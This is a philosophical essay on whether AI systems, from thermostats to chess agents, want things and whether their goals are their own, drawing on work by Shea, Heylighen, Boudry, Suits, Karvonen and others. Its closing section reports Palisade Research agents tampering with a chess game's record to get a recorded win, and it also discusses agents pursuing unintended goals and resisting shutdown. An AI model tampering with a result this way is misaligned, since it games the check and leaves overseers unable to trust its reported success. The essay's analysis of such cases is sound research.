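On the accounts so far, a system could want to win without minding if it lost. Many people find this absurd, and some theories of desire rule it out. Cappelen and Dever discuss one such theory from Timothy Schroeder's survey of the field, on which a creature typically wants something to be true if and only if the creature is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. A model would then want to win only if it were disposed to enjoy an apparent win and dislike an apparent loss.

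Heylighen (2026) argues in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* that no current model is sentient. A living thing has to find energy, repair damage and fend off threats or it dies, so some states are good for it and others are bad. Feelings evolved to register which is which. Current AI systems don't maintain themselves in this way, so Heylighen concludes that they have no feelings. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, also distinguishes organisms from AI agents, by whether their purposes are their own. Heylighen's account explains well why animals have feelings, but it doesn't show that feelings can't arise in any other way. He would need to show that to rule them out in a machine that doesn't repair itself.

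The usual objection to feeling-based accounts is that they exclude too much. Cappelen and Dever point out that people have plenty of dispassionate desires. Dever, for example, wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure when it seems to him that he has. If he can want to run without that pleasure, a model's lack of pleasure does not show that it lacks desires.

Defenders of the feeling-based account can reasonably reply that it includes displeasure as well as pleasure, and that it concerns dispositions, not constant sensations. Someone who is asleep can still want to win tomorrow's game, because losing it would hurt. A runner who expects no joy from the race may still be upset if an injury keeps him out of it. A real counterexample would be a person who pursued a goal but would feel nothing whether it succeeded or failed. Such a person may be possible, and I would be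 inclined to say that they wanted something, but the example of an ordinary reluctant runner does not refute the account.

Cappelen and Dever have two further answers. The first is to treat pleasure and displeasure as states that motivate action, whatever they feel like. This keeps the word "pleasure" but drops the feeling, which is what the objector cared about. The second is that there is strong evidence that models have desires, so if desires require pleasure, models have pleasure too. A sceptic can argue instead that models lack pleasure and therefore lack desires. Which argument is better depends on how strong the evidence for desires is. If that evidence consists of behaviour that can be explained without feeling, the sceptic's argument is stronger.

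The dispute matters more for some questions than for others. Gowers asks whether AI might kill people, and an agent that steered towards that result would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. Whether switching off an agent in the middle of a game is bad for the agent may depend on whether it feels anything, although Cappelen and Dever think a thwarted goal can be bad for a model even if the model feels nothing.

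The table applies the four accounts to each case. The desire in question is to win at chess or, for the thermostat, to have the room at 20 °C.

| Case | Interpretationism | Dispositionalism | Representationalism and functionalism | Feeling-based accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: a simple rule predicts it just as well | Only in a very weak sense: it has one means and no substitute | Doubtful: the dial setting has one fixed effect | No |
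| Chess engine | Yes, within the game | Yes, within the game | Plausibly: its scoring favours wins and selects its moves | No |
| Base model | No: "continues as these players would" predicts better | No: it produces blunders for weak players and moves for both sides | Unproven: it may represent the players' aims without sharing them | No good evidence |
| AI agent | Often yes, within a task | Disputed: the aim may change with the prompt | Open: it needs a state that favours winning | No good evidence; Heylighen says no |
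| Person in a tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Are AI agents stable enough to want anything?

People argue most about AI agents, and much of the argument is about stability. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models also have the robust dispositions to act that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not think that lacking a body stops a language model from wanting things. Some models control robot arms, and a person who only ever exchanged text could obviously want things. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the split. GPT-3 made higher offers after it had played the responder, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same.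 Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of strategy in these results. The evidence seems weak to me, because people probably also offer more after playing the responder, and a good forecast of human play would include that.

Programming agents are better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write down a plan, test their code and revise the plan when a test fails. We naturally say that such an agent believes the fault is in one file and wants the tests to pass. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user's prompt sets the goal, a new session normally starts without memory of the last, and the agent's behavior comes from a mix of pretraining, later training and instructions with no clear order of priority among them.

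The first two seem less serious than the third. A soldier's goals also come from someone else's orders, and a person can want something for only an afternoon. But a slight change in the phrasing of a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If the agent's apparent goals change with such small details, there may be no single thing it is disposed to bring about. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

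They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that the one playing chess with you wants to beat you and has no interest in the poem another one wrote yesterday. Or perhaps all the conversations express one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second reply has the same problem as the lectern. "It wants to please the user" fits a win, a deliberate loss and a polite refusal, so it explains none of them unless it rules something out in advance. The first reply is more promising, but an agent that exists for one conversation still has to keep its aim within that conversation when the wording changes.

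Cappelen and Dever are far more confident, partly because they start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, rather than from a theory of desire that it must satisfy. They then reason as people do about each other, treating answering as an action and actions as evidence of goals. They stress that this is an argument from evidence. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you may conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be in the same position. Similarly, a sceptic has to identify something that ChatGPT lacks and show that goals require it, because merely imagining a mindless system that behaves like ChatGPT does not refute the argument.

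On this view, some of a model's goals are lasting, such as answering users helpfully, and others are temporary, such as winning a game. Cappelen and Dever also deny that these goals are always imposed. If you give ChatGPT a chess position and ask it to choose whether to play for a win or a loss, it will choose and then play accordingly. Playing for a loss is a useful test because few recorded games contain a player who is trying to get mated. If a model did this well against an opponent who avoided giving mate, predicting ordinary human play would be a poor explanation of its moves. It would also show that a single request can reverse the model's goal.

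Cappelen and Dever explain where a language model's aims come from by extending an idea from biology. A heart has the aim of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. Training likewise keeps the network settings that score well and weakens those that score badly, so they think it would be arbitrary to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can. That may be right, but selection gives a heart a function without making it want anything, so the case that a model has wants must rest on its behaviour.

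The analogy with Jones is weaker than it looks. A knife is good evidence because innocent people rarely stand over corpses holding one. Fluent talk about goals is good evidence of goals among humans for the same reason, but a model trained on human text would talk like that whether or not it had any. Long, flexible behavior is harder to explain without goals. Goldstein and Levinstein propose varying the prompts in games to see whether a model's strategy persists. For the chess agent, you could reword the instruction, rename the tool that submits moves or add an irrelevant paragraph. If the agent still reaches checkmate, a dispositionalist has good reason to say that it wants to win, at least for the length of the game. If it starts to drift from that goal as soon as the wording changes, what looked like wanting to win was mostly a response to the particular prompt.

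## Whether a system's goals can be its own

A guided missile that turns to follow a fleeing aircraft acts for a purpose, but the purpose belongs to the people who fired it. Many critics see AI agents the same way. They accept that a chess-playing agent acts in order to win, and some would say it wants to win in the behavioural sense. But they deny that winning is its own purpose, because the user asked for a win and the developers trained the model to do what users ask.

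A system's purpose is its own if it arises from the system itself and was not imposed by its makers or users. Not every definition of agency requires such a purpose. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which a system could have wherever its aims came from. Willem Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, is closer to the critics and treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design.

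### Shea's argument

Shea argues in the journal *Mind & Language* (November 2026) that purposes of one's own separate living things from all current AI agents. The argument has four premises:

1. Living things and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which merely cause things to happen.
2. A purpose is an agent's own only if it arises in the agent, together with the agent's goal-directed behaviour.
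3. The purposes of living things arise in this way.
4. The purposes of current AI agents do not, even when the agents pursue goals that nobody intended.

It follows that current AI agents act for externally imposed purposes. Premise 1 contradicts the conclusion of the argument from prediction, so Shea and someone like Gowers disagree about whose purposes an AI agent serves, not about whether it has any.

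Premises 2 and 3 depend on how a purpose could arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", as Shea puts it. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This takes it out of danger often enough that it survives and can tumble again. Escaping the chemical is therefore part of the reason the bacterium is still there to behave this way, and nobody outside the bacterium had to want it to escape.

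When the chess agent mates on f7, the win does not keep it running. A user has to start the next game, whether the agent won or lost. During training, wins did strengthen the computations that led to them, but only because the developers had decided to reward wins. If they had rewarded losses, the same process would have produced an agent that tries to get mated.

Premise 4 also covers training that goes wrong. Suppose the agent's opponents in training usually lost once their queen was captured, and the agent learned to chase queens. Later it captures a queen when it could have given checkmate on that move. Its developers did not want that, but the aim still came from their reward and their choice of opponents. Similarly, a clerk who mishears an order and carries out the wrong one is not acting on a plan of his own.

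Shea says that the condition is "not organocentric", meaning that it doesn't require cells or carbon, and sees tiny hints that AI systems could come to meet it. An agent that earned the money for its own servers, and whose aims changed according to what kept it running, would be much closer to the bacterium. Shea thinks developers can choose not to build such systems. They could keep making AI more powerful as a tool while living things remained the only source of purposes.

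### Unity of purpose

An agent with several goals also has to combine them. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that accounts of AI agency usually overlook this. *Representation and Agency*, Shea's summary from April 2026, gives the example of a buffet with friends who will think less of you if you gorge yourself. You want both the food and their respect, so you have to weigh one against the other in a fairly stable way. If you hold back one moment and gorge yourself the next, you undo what you have just achieved.

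Interpretationism already includes this requirement, because goals explain behaviour well only if the behaviour is reasonably coherent. Representationalism does not, so researchers might find one state in a network that represents winning and another that represents pleasing the user, with nothing that settles how much each counts. Such a chess agent might give up a rook to cheer up a losing user, then spend ten moves trying to win back the material. Shea points out that this danger grows as systems become more sophisticated, since they have more ways to work against themselves. The requirement is only for some unity, since people are often incoherent too.

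Unified goals are not necessarily a system's own. A chess engine never works against itself in this way, yet few people conclude that winning is the engine's own goal. Still, trade-offs are a good place to look for ownership. If nobody told the agent how much material to give up to keep the user in a good mood, and it makes the same trade-off across many games, that trade-off did not come from an instruction. It may have come from training, and then the question is whether training counts as imposing it.

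### Having something at stake

A stronger biological view is that only systems that maintain themselves can have goals of their own. Heylighen traces both feelings and goals to self-maintenance. The relevant kind of self-maintenance is autopoiesis, or self-production, in which an organism keeps rebuilding its own parts. A language model is more like a hammer on a table, which does nothing until someone picks it up. When a conversation stops, no process inside the model keeps itself running.

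The hammer is a better comparison for a chatbot than for an agent, which can work for hours after a single instruction. But a system can run for a long time without maintaining itself, as a washing machine does. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is a harder case, since it does keep itself running. Heylighen would presumably exclude it because it does not make or repair its own parts.

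It is less clear why repairing your own parts should make your other goals yours. A chess player's wish to win has little to do with staying alive, and a hunger striker pursues a goal that threatens her life. Heylighen could reply that self-maintenance produced the first beings for whom things could go well or badly, and that people's other goals build on that. Caring may have begun this way in animals, but, as with feelings, it could also arise in other ways.

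Heylighen suggests testing whether a system has its own goals by seeing how it reacts to threats to its continuation. This test would be hard to interpret for agents, because an agent that is only trying to finish a task also has a reason to avoid being stopped before it finishes.

*Desire homuncularism*, a conference abstract that builds on Dennett's late work, adds the condition that a system really cares about something only if it consists of parts that care in simpler ways. A volunteer club's goals come from what its members want, so they shift when members join or leave, whereas a company still pursues profit after it replaces an employee. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is like the company in this respect, and current language models may be too. The comparison brings out a real difference, but a club's members are people, who plainly care about things. It takes a further argument to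 show that the cells in a player's brain care in any similar way.

The philosopher John Haugeland made the best-known complaint of this kind: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) credit the line to a 1979 essay on understanding natural language. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), an article in *Continental Philosophy Review*, connects it with care and with the capacity to take responsibility, so the complaint is about more than feelings. A player might notice that her last move was illegal after her opponent has missed it. If she points it out and takes the move back, even though this loses her the game, she is holding herself to the rules. A program that cannot submit illegal moves does nothing comparable.

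This makes the complaint more precise, but it also sets a high standard. A toddler who grabs a biscuit takes no responsibility for anything, yet the wish for the biscuit is the toddler's own. Haugeland's claim may be true of understanding, which was its subject, but not of purposes.

### Boudry's two kinds of goal

In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who writes about evolution, ties a system's stake in its goals to replication. Boudry thinks the word "goal" covers two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across contexts and come with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry says most stories about AI taking over assume that these targets will turn into drives.

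A moth with false eyes on its wings has no idea that it is deceiving anyone, but Boudry still counts this as deception because genes for better markings benefit by becoming more common. Once a language model is in use, whether it fools anybody has no effect on its future copies, so Boudry concludes that it produces only the appearance of deception.

Having goals of one's own doesn't require a stake in reproduction. A neutered dog still wants food, even though its drives can't spread its genes by producing offspring. Boudry could answer that the dog inherited those drives from ancestors that did reproduce, but that would make a history of selection the requirement, and a trained model has one too.

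Boudry's description of AI targets as narrow and short-lived is better evidence against ownership, though it may not stay true. One reader replied that AI had no goals a year or so ago, when it was just a chatbot, but that agents now pursue goals for about an hour, and that this length of time doubles roughly every seven months. Boudry has in mind goals that survive a change of prompt, and working on longer tasks does not by itself give an agent such goals. Longer tasks do show, however, that "myopic" describes particular systems at a particular time rather than digital systems in general.

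### A conscript, a sheepdog and a queen-hunter

Where a goal came from does not determine whose goal it is. A conscript, for example, may at first dig trenches only to avoid punishment. If a year later he believes that the town behind him is worth defending, and would stay even if the army released him, then defending it has become his own goal, even though the army gave it to him.

Shea's defenders can explain this. The conscript already had purposes, such as protecting his family, and he took up the army's aim because of them. The chess agent had no earlier purposes that could lead it to take up winning. But people did not adopt their first purposes either. Evolution gave babies their hunger, and parents shape much of what comes later. László Polgár planned to raise his children as prodigies and trained his daughters in chess from early childhood. Judit Polgár became the strongest female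 player in history, and it would be strange to say that the wish to win her games was her father's and not hers.

Evolution differs from a training run in a way that helps Shea, because it has no purposes to impose. But if we learned that aliens had steered human evolution by selecting our ancestors for curiosity, our curiosity would still be our own.

The sheepdog is a real case of the same kind. Breeders chose dogs that stalk and circle sheep without biting them, and for most of history, as Boudry notes, they knew nothing about genetics. The dog wants to herd, as its breeders intended, but a border collie with no sheep may also try to round up children, which no breeder asked for. If herding can be the dog's own purpose even though humans selected for it, then human selection alone does not prevent winning from being the chess agent's own purpose. Domestication made dogs docile without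 taking away their wants, so even if today's AI systems are "fully domesticated", as Boudry calls them, that does not show that they lack wants.

Unlike the agent, the dog also gets hungry and tired and can be hurt, and it weighs herding against all of these. Heylighen's view easily accounts for this difference. Shea's view implies that the dog, like any organism, has purposes of its own, but it is less clear whether herding is one of them, since that purpose began with people. I think the best argument that the chess agent's goals are not its own depends much more on what the agent lacks now than on how it was trained.

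The agent that chases queens is the hardest of the three cases. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that an AI's sub-goals are meaningless apart from the aims that people set, just as running past a defender means nothing unless you are trying to score. His argument works for an agent that captures a queen as a step towards mate, but not for one that captures the queen instead of mating. That agent's sub-goal no longer serves its original aim, yet it still explains the move.

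In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents but supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given examples, does not. Reinforcement learning responds to the later consequences of an output, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on the situations they face next. On this account, a trained system could have a goal that no person had in mind.

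That would not by itself make the goal the system's own. Shea's defenders would say that the clerk who misheard the order still has no plan of his own. But somebody gave the clerk an order, whereas nobody told the agent to chase queens, and "externally imposed" is a strange name for a purpose that nobody outside the system had. Shea's two categories may leave out a third, for purposes that belong to neither the makers nor the system.

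Training rewarded wins, so the queen-hunter is making a mistake when it takes the queen and misses checkmate. It has failed at its function. A heart that beats irregularly fails in the same sense, and no one thinks the heart has a purpose of its own, so this kind of failure doesn't show that the agent's goal is its own.

### Dung's graded account

If ownership depends on several features, and a system can have some without the others, a yes-or-no answer won't show which ones it has. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes grading agency along five dimensions instead. The table applies them to the sheepdog and to a chess agent that plays on a website.

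| Dimension | What raises the score | Sheepdog | Chess agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations; at a high level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | High | High within the game |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; learning and developing new goals | High | Low: it waits for an instruction |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | High | Low: it acts only on a website |
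| Planning | Making decisions that depend on each other over a long period | Modest | Higher, within the game |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons as reasons | Doubtful | Disputed |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The dog scores higher on autonomy and the chess agent on planning, so neither has more agency overall. A system needs some goal-directedness to score on any other dimension, so a system with no goals is not an agent.

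The account allows an agent to come from evolution, design or anything else. It includes ownership in two of its requirements, one for high autonomy and one for intentionality. High autonomy requires the ability to develop goals that the designer did not deliberately supply, so the queen-hunter shows a little of it. Intentionality requires reasons that belong to the system. Dung proposes that a system can make reasons its own by reflecting on them and endorsing or rejecting them, as the conscript does when he decides that the town is worth defending.

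This is a more useful way to compare systems than asking whether their goals are really theirs, because researchers can test each part separately. To find out whether an animal chooses actions by the value of their outcomes, experimenters make a food less attractive and see whether the animal stops working for it. Similarly, they could change what counts as a win and see whether the chess agent changes its play. Some of Dung's scores seem too generous. Dung credits language models with the goal of accurate text prediction, but this explains as little about the models' behavior as a wish to stay put explains about the lectern's.

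Haugeland's followers will raise the more basic objection that a system could score as high as possible on all five dimensions and still not give a damn. Dung accepts something close to this. None of the dimensions requires conscious experience, so the account allows, at least conceptually, for a full agent that feels nothing.

### What follows from denying ownership

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Some philosophers think that a certain kind of agency is enough for moral status, even without feeling. If that kind of agency requires purposes of one's own, AI agents whose goals are not their own cannot have moral status on this basis. Dung adds that having goals in the minimal sense is not enough, because the goals must also matter to the system, perhaps because it endorses them. But the dominant view ties moral status to the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant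 experiences. On that view, it would be wrong to hurt a sheepdog even if all its goals came from its breeders, and the same would be true of an AI system that could suffer.

Denying that a system owns its goals bears less directly on blame. Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, defines a morally responsible agent as one that it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish for an action. An imposed purpose does not always excuse an agent. We blame a soldier who shoots prisoners on orders, because he could have seen that it was wrong and refused. If we should not blame a chess agent for cheating, the better reason is probably that it cannot see that cheating is wrong and refuse to do it. Denying ownership also does not settle which person to blame. Nobody wanted the agent to chase queens, but people can be at fault for outcomes they did not want,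 as a dog's owner can be for not taking care to prevent a bite.

Whether a system's goals are its own matters much less for predicting its behaviour. A pilot chased by a missile gains nothing from learning that the missile's purpose is not its own. In a reply quoted by Boudry, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, similarly says that people in AI laboratories talk about a model's motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that there are other ways to make sense of what AI systems do. That may be so, but any alternative account would have to predict the same behaviour, including agents' pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Barnaby Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, argues that modern AI systems are neither traditional tools nor full agents, and that they can still undermine people's goals. Heylighen's conclusion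 that the lack of sentience makes alignment a much less severe problem therefore needs further support.

*Desire homuncularism* gives a reason to think that ownership affects behaviour. A system that is indifferent to its goals should be easier to shut down, while one that really cares about them is more likely to fight for them. This could be true as a tendency, but how hard a system is to shut down depends on how persistently and skilfully it pursues its goal, and an indifferent system may do that very well.

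Whether a system's goals are its own probably matters more when nobody has given it anything to do. A hungry dog goes looking for food. Boudry says that an AI system left without a request will sit there until the end of time. That is a fair prediction about a model that runs only when prompted, but a weaker one about an agent whose last instruction was to keep going.

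## Playing a game, trying to win, and winning

When a chess program wins, people often say that it wanted to. They may mean any of four things:

1. The program won, meaning that it reached a winning position under the rules.
2. It made moves in the game.
3. It tried to win, choosing its moves because they lead to winning.
4. It cared about winning.

Among people, playing a game, trying to win, and winning often do not occur together. A beginner who moves pieces at random may checkmate by chance and win without trying to. A father who lets his daughter beat him makes moves but tries to lose. Someone who plays for a fee may try hard to win but care only about the fee.

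The record of a game shows who made the moves and who won, but it seldom shows whether the winner was trying to win, because the winning move is often the one most people would play anyway. Trying to win is wanting to win in the behavioural sense, while caring about winning is wanting to win in the felt sense.

### What it takes to play a game

Bernard Suits (1967) points out in *What Is a Game?* that a poker player wins only if he gains money by means that the rules of poker permit. Leaving with more money than he brought isn't enough, because someone at the table may have repaid him a debt, or he may have hit another player on the head and taken the money.

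Suits's definition of playing a game has four parts. The player aims at a specific state of affairs and uses only means that the rules permit. The rules exclude more efficient means, and the player accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. According to Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Suits later called this acceptance the lusory attitude and the state of affairs the prelusory goal, which can be described without mentioning the game.

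In golf, the prelusory goal is for a ball to end up in a hole. It would be more efficient to carry the ball over and drop it in, but golfers hit it with a club from several hundred yards away because they couldn't play golf otherwise.

The lusory attitude is meant to exclude cases like this one. A man sees someone about to murder a colleague. He has a loaded pistol, but he is committed to never killing, so he runs to grab the attacker's weapon and arrives too late. He pursued a goal under a rule that excluded the most efficient means, but he wasn't playing a game, because he had a moral reason to obey the rule, unlike a golfer who obeys the rule against carrying the ball to the hole.

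In chess, the prelusory goal is an arrangement of pieces in which the opposing king cannot escape. You could produce one by sliding a knight along a diagonal, but you would not have won, because winning means getting there by legal moves. Suits therefore separates reaching the arrangement from winning, and winning from trying to win. He takes playing to be trying to win, so on his view the random mover isn't really playing. Whether someone is playing is also separate from how much they care. Suits imagines a golfer so devoted to golf that his wife and six children end up destitute, and insists that golf is still a game even though it has taken over the man's life.

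Suits says little about why people want to play. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes achievement play, in which people play to win, from striving play, in which they adopt the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen played racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and tried hard to win during each game. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could sensibly have refused because the games would have become one-sided, whereas someone who simply wanted to win would have accepted.

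Nguyen also describes friends who open a new board game and learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them cared about green tokens before, but they work hard to collect them during the game, then sweep them into a plastic bag when it ends. Nguyen calls such aims disposable ends.

A chess agent's aim likewise comes from a text and disappears when the conversation ends, but that doesn't mean it isn't an aim. The friends, though, had lasting reasons to adopt theirs, such as enjoying each other's company. *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"* objects that Nguyen treats people as enduring, goal-driven agents, when human agency is "fluid and fleeting". If so, people are more like the chess agent than they seem. But Nguyen's refusal of the lessons makes sense only if he had an interest that outlasted any one game. You could look for a similar lasting interest in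 an agent by letting it choose its opponents. An agent that wanted wins would pick the weakest, while one that wanted the struggle would pick an equal.

### Was Deep Blue playing chess?

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Two years later, in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle argued that Deep Blue had not been playing chess, because it was manipulating symbols that meant nothing to it, while Kasparov was consciously looking at a board and working out how to win.

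This draws on Searle's best-known thought experiment, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle sits in a room and follows a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His replies convince the people outside that there is a Chinese speaker in the room, but he understands no Chinese. If the characters stood for chess positions and moves, and the program were good enough, he would win games without ever learning that chess exists. The blog post *Computers won't be reading Plato any time soon, Part 2* accepts this part of Searle's case and puts Deep Blue on a level with a pocket calculator.

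Searle was reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had used Deep Blue to compare how people and machines approach chess, never as evidence of superior machine intelligence. His reply corrects the record about the book but does not address Searle's argument. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) saw a clash between the intuitions of traditional philosophy of mind and those of newer sciences of the mind. Those on Moravec's side usually reply that the man is only one component, and that we should ask whether the whole system understands.

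Searle's argument is also weaker for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for "rain" refers to something outside the language, and the man in the room has no way to connect the word with the weather. A knight doesn't refer to anything. It is whatever starts on certain squares and moves in a certain way, so a bottle cap can replace a missing piece. Deep Blue's symbol for a knight had that role in its calculations. Searle could correctly answer that someone still has to know chess is a game, and that Deep Blue did not, but most people mean less than that when they ask whether a computer is playing chess.

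Deep Blue searched for moves that led to winning, made them, and won, but it had no stake in the result. The Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* recalls that in 1999 Kasparov was still shouting "Machine cannot beat me!", and remarks that Deep Blue had caused him a torment it could never suffer itself. If Searle's complaint is that Deep Blue didn't care, few people will disagree, but it doesn't follow that Deep Blue wasn't trying to win.

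Suits's definition gives a different reason to doubt that Deep Blue was playing. Deep Blue considered only legal moves, so it could not cheat and never had to accept the rules. If playing requires the lusory attitude, Deep Blue was not playing, however well it understood chess. This reasoning does not apply to an AI agent with access to the computer running the game, because that agent can break the rules.

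### Models that learned chess from game records

Deep Blue searched for good moves because its programmers designed it to. A base model trained only on game records has no such programming, but it may still play well.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each character of a game record was one token, and the models learned only to predict the next character. The larger model, which had 50 million weights, was never given the rules, but 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not repeating memorized games.

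Karvonen then used probes to read the position from the model's internal activity, as other researchers had done with Othello. The best probes identified what stood on a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes on a network with random weights. To check that the model relied on this internal record of the board, Karvonen erased a piece from the record and left the transcript unchanged. The share of the model's moves that would be legal without that piece rose from about 41% to 92%.

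The model also represented the players' skill. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, although the model was never given ratings. Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a skill signal that could be turned up or down while the model played. The table shows the model's score against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo, with a draw counted as half a win.

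| Start of the game | Model unchanged | Skill signal raised | Skill signal lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Some games began with random moves, which look like the work of very weak players, and Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The unchanged model scored 16.7% in them, but 43.2% once Karvonen raised the skill signal. So the model could play much better than it did, and it seems to have continued the games as weak players would.

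A player who is trying to win does not start playing badly just because the earlier moves were bad. Some of the drop from 69.6% probably happened because 20 random moves can leave a player in a lost position, or in one unlike anything the model has seen. But that can't explain why raising the skill signal more than doubled the score from the same kind of start.

Karvonen's skill signal apparently controls how well the imagined players play rather than what they are trying to achieve. Lowering it makes the model's results much worse while more than 98% of its moves remain legal, so it may look like the switch from "White wins" to "White loses" that would reveal a desire in a network. But weak players want to win too. They leave pieces undefended by oversight, whereas a player who wanted to lose would look for ways to give them away.

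A model trained only to continue games can play better than the players it learned from, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained three models of about the same size on Lichess games, leaving out every game with a player rated above 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The training didn't reward winning or give the models any information about ratings. Under the right settings, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500.

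The right setting was a low temperature. Temperature is a number in the program that picks tokens, and lowering it shifts more of the choices to the model's most likely token. Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and that the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. A well-trained model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from these numbers as they stand, so it plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares each number and rescales them to add up to 1:

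0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73

At a temperature near zero, the model plays its top choice almost every time. This works like a vote among the weak players, in which the move most of them agree on beats their separate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model sampling at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best of its sources, because its expected result is then an average of theirs.

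In real games, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the gain was much larger. The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' moves vary less, and they did find less variety in those games. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, so it can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

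Outplaying the players it learned from is poor evidence that a model is trying to win, because lowering the temperature can produce this improvement just by favouring the most popular move. The same setting makes the model play worse when the popular move is a mistake. If 60% of weak players fall into a trap and 40% avoid it, lowering the temperature raises the model's probability of falling into it from 0.6 to almost 1. The network is the same at every temperature, and the program that applies the temperature contains no information about chess.

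The model may have some grasp of who is winning. When Zhang and colleagues mapped its internal activity, positions that were already decided ended up apart from positions that were still open. But a commentator can also know who is winning without trying to win. Evidence that the model is trying to win would have to show that it picks moves for their effect on the result, and Karvonen's games with random openings suggest that it doesn't. Models like these make moves and often win, but they are probably only trying to continue the record.

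Karvonen contrasts models that predict text with AlphaZero, which was built to win. Reinforcement learning can also reward a language model for winning, in which case reproducing weak players' blunders no longer increases its reward.

Repeating Karvonen's experiment on a language model rewarded for winning would be a good test of whether the model tries to win, though it could rule this out more easily than establish it. If the model is trying to win, it should play at full strength as soon as the random moves end, and raising a skill signal should help little. If it still plays down to the level of the earlier moves, the model has learned little from the reward beyond good moves for ordinary games. Even playing at full strength would not prove that it aims at winning, because a model that had learned to try to capture queens might also do well.

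### Tampering with a lost game

Anyone who rewards a model for winning, or asks an agent to win, needs a way to tell whether it won. A program that only reads the recorded result will accept a win that the agent got by tampering with the record.

In 2025 Palisade Research told AI agents to win against a strong chess engine. Some ran on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering. Several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tampered with the game when they were losing. GPT-4o, which lacks this training, did so only after the researchers told it that normal play would not work.

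Suits would say that these agents stopped playing when they cheated, so their cheating doesn't show that they badly wanted to win. He says a poker player who cheats to get the pot has changed his goal "from winning a game to gaining money". You can't win at chess by breaking its rules, just as you can't win a golf tournament by lying about your score, even if you are given the trophy.

But the agents may have had the same goal throughout. Suits imagines being in a labyrinth when a friend appears overhead in a helicopter and offers a lift. Someone who only wants to be outside will accept, while someone who wants to find the way out will decline. Until the helicopter arrives, both walk the passages looking for an exit. Similarly, an agent that wants a recorded win will play legal chess for as long as that seems to be working. The tampering suggests that the agent wanted only a recorded win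 from the first move, and so never had the lusory attitude.

In everyday speech, a cheat wants to win, because people use "win" loosely to mean being declared the winner. In that sense, the tampering is evidence that the agent wanted to win. It met an obstacle and found another route to the same result, which is the kind of persistence that dispositionalists look for. The tampering is also hard to explain as a forecast of ordinary chess, since game records contain legal moves and resignations. But it is evidence of a desire for the recorded result, which is not what people usually mean when they say that a program wants to win at chess.

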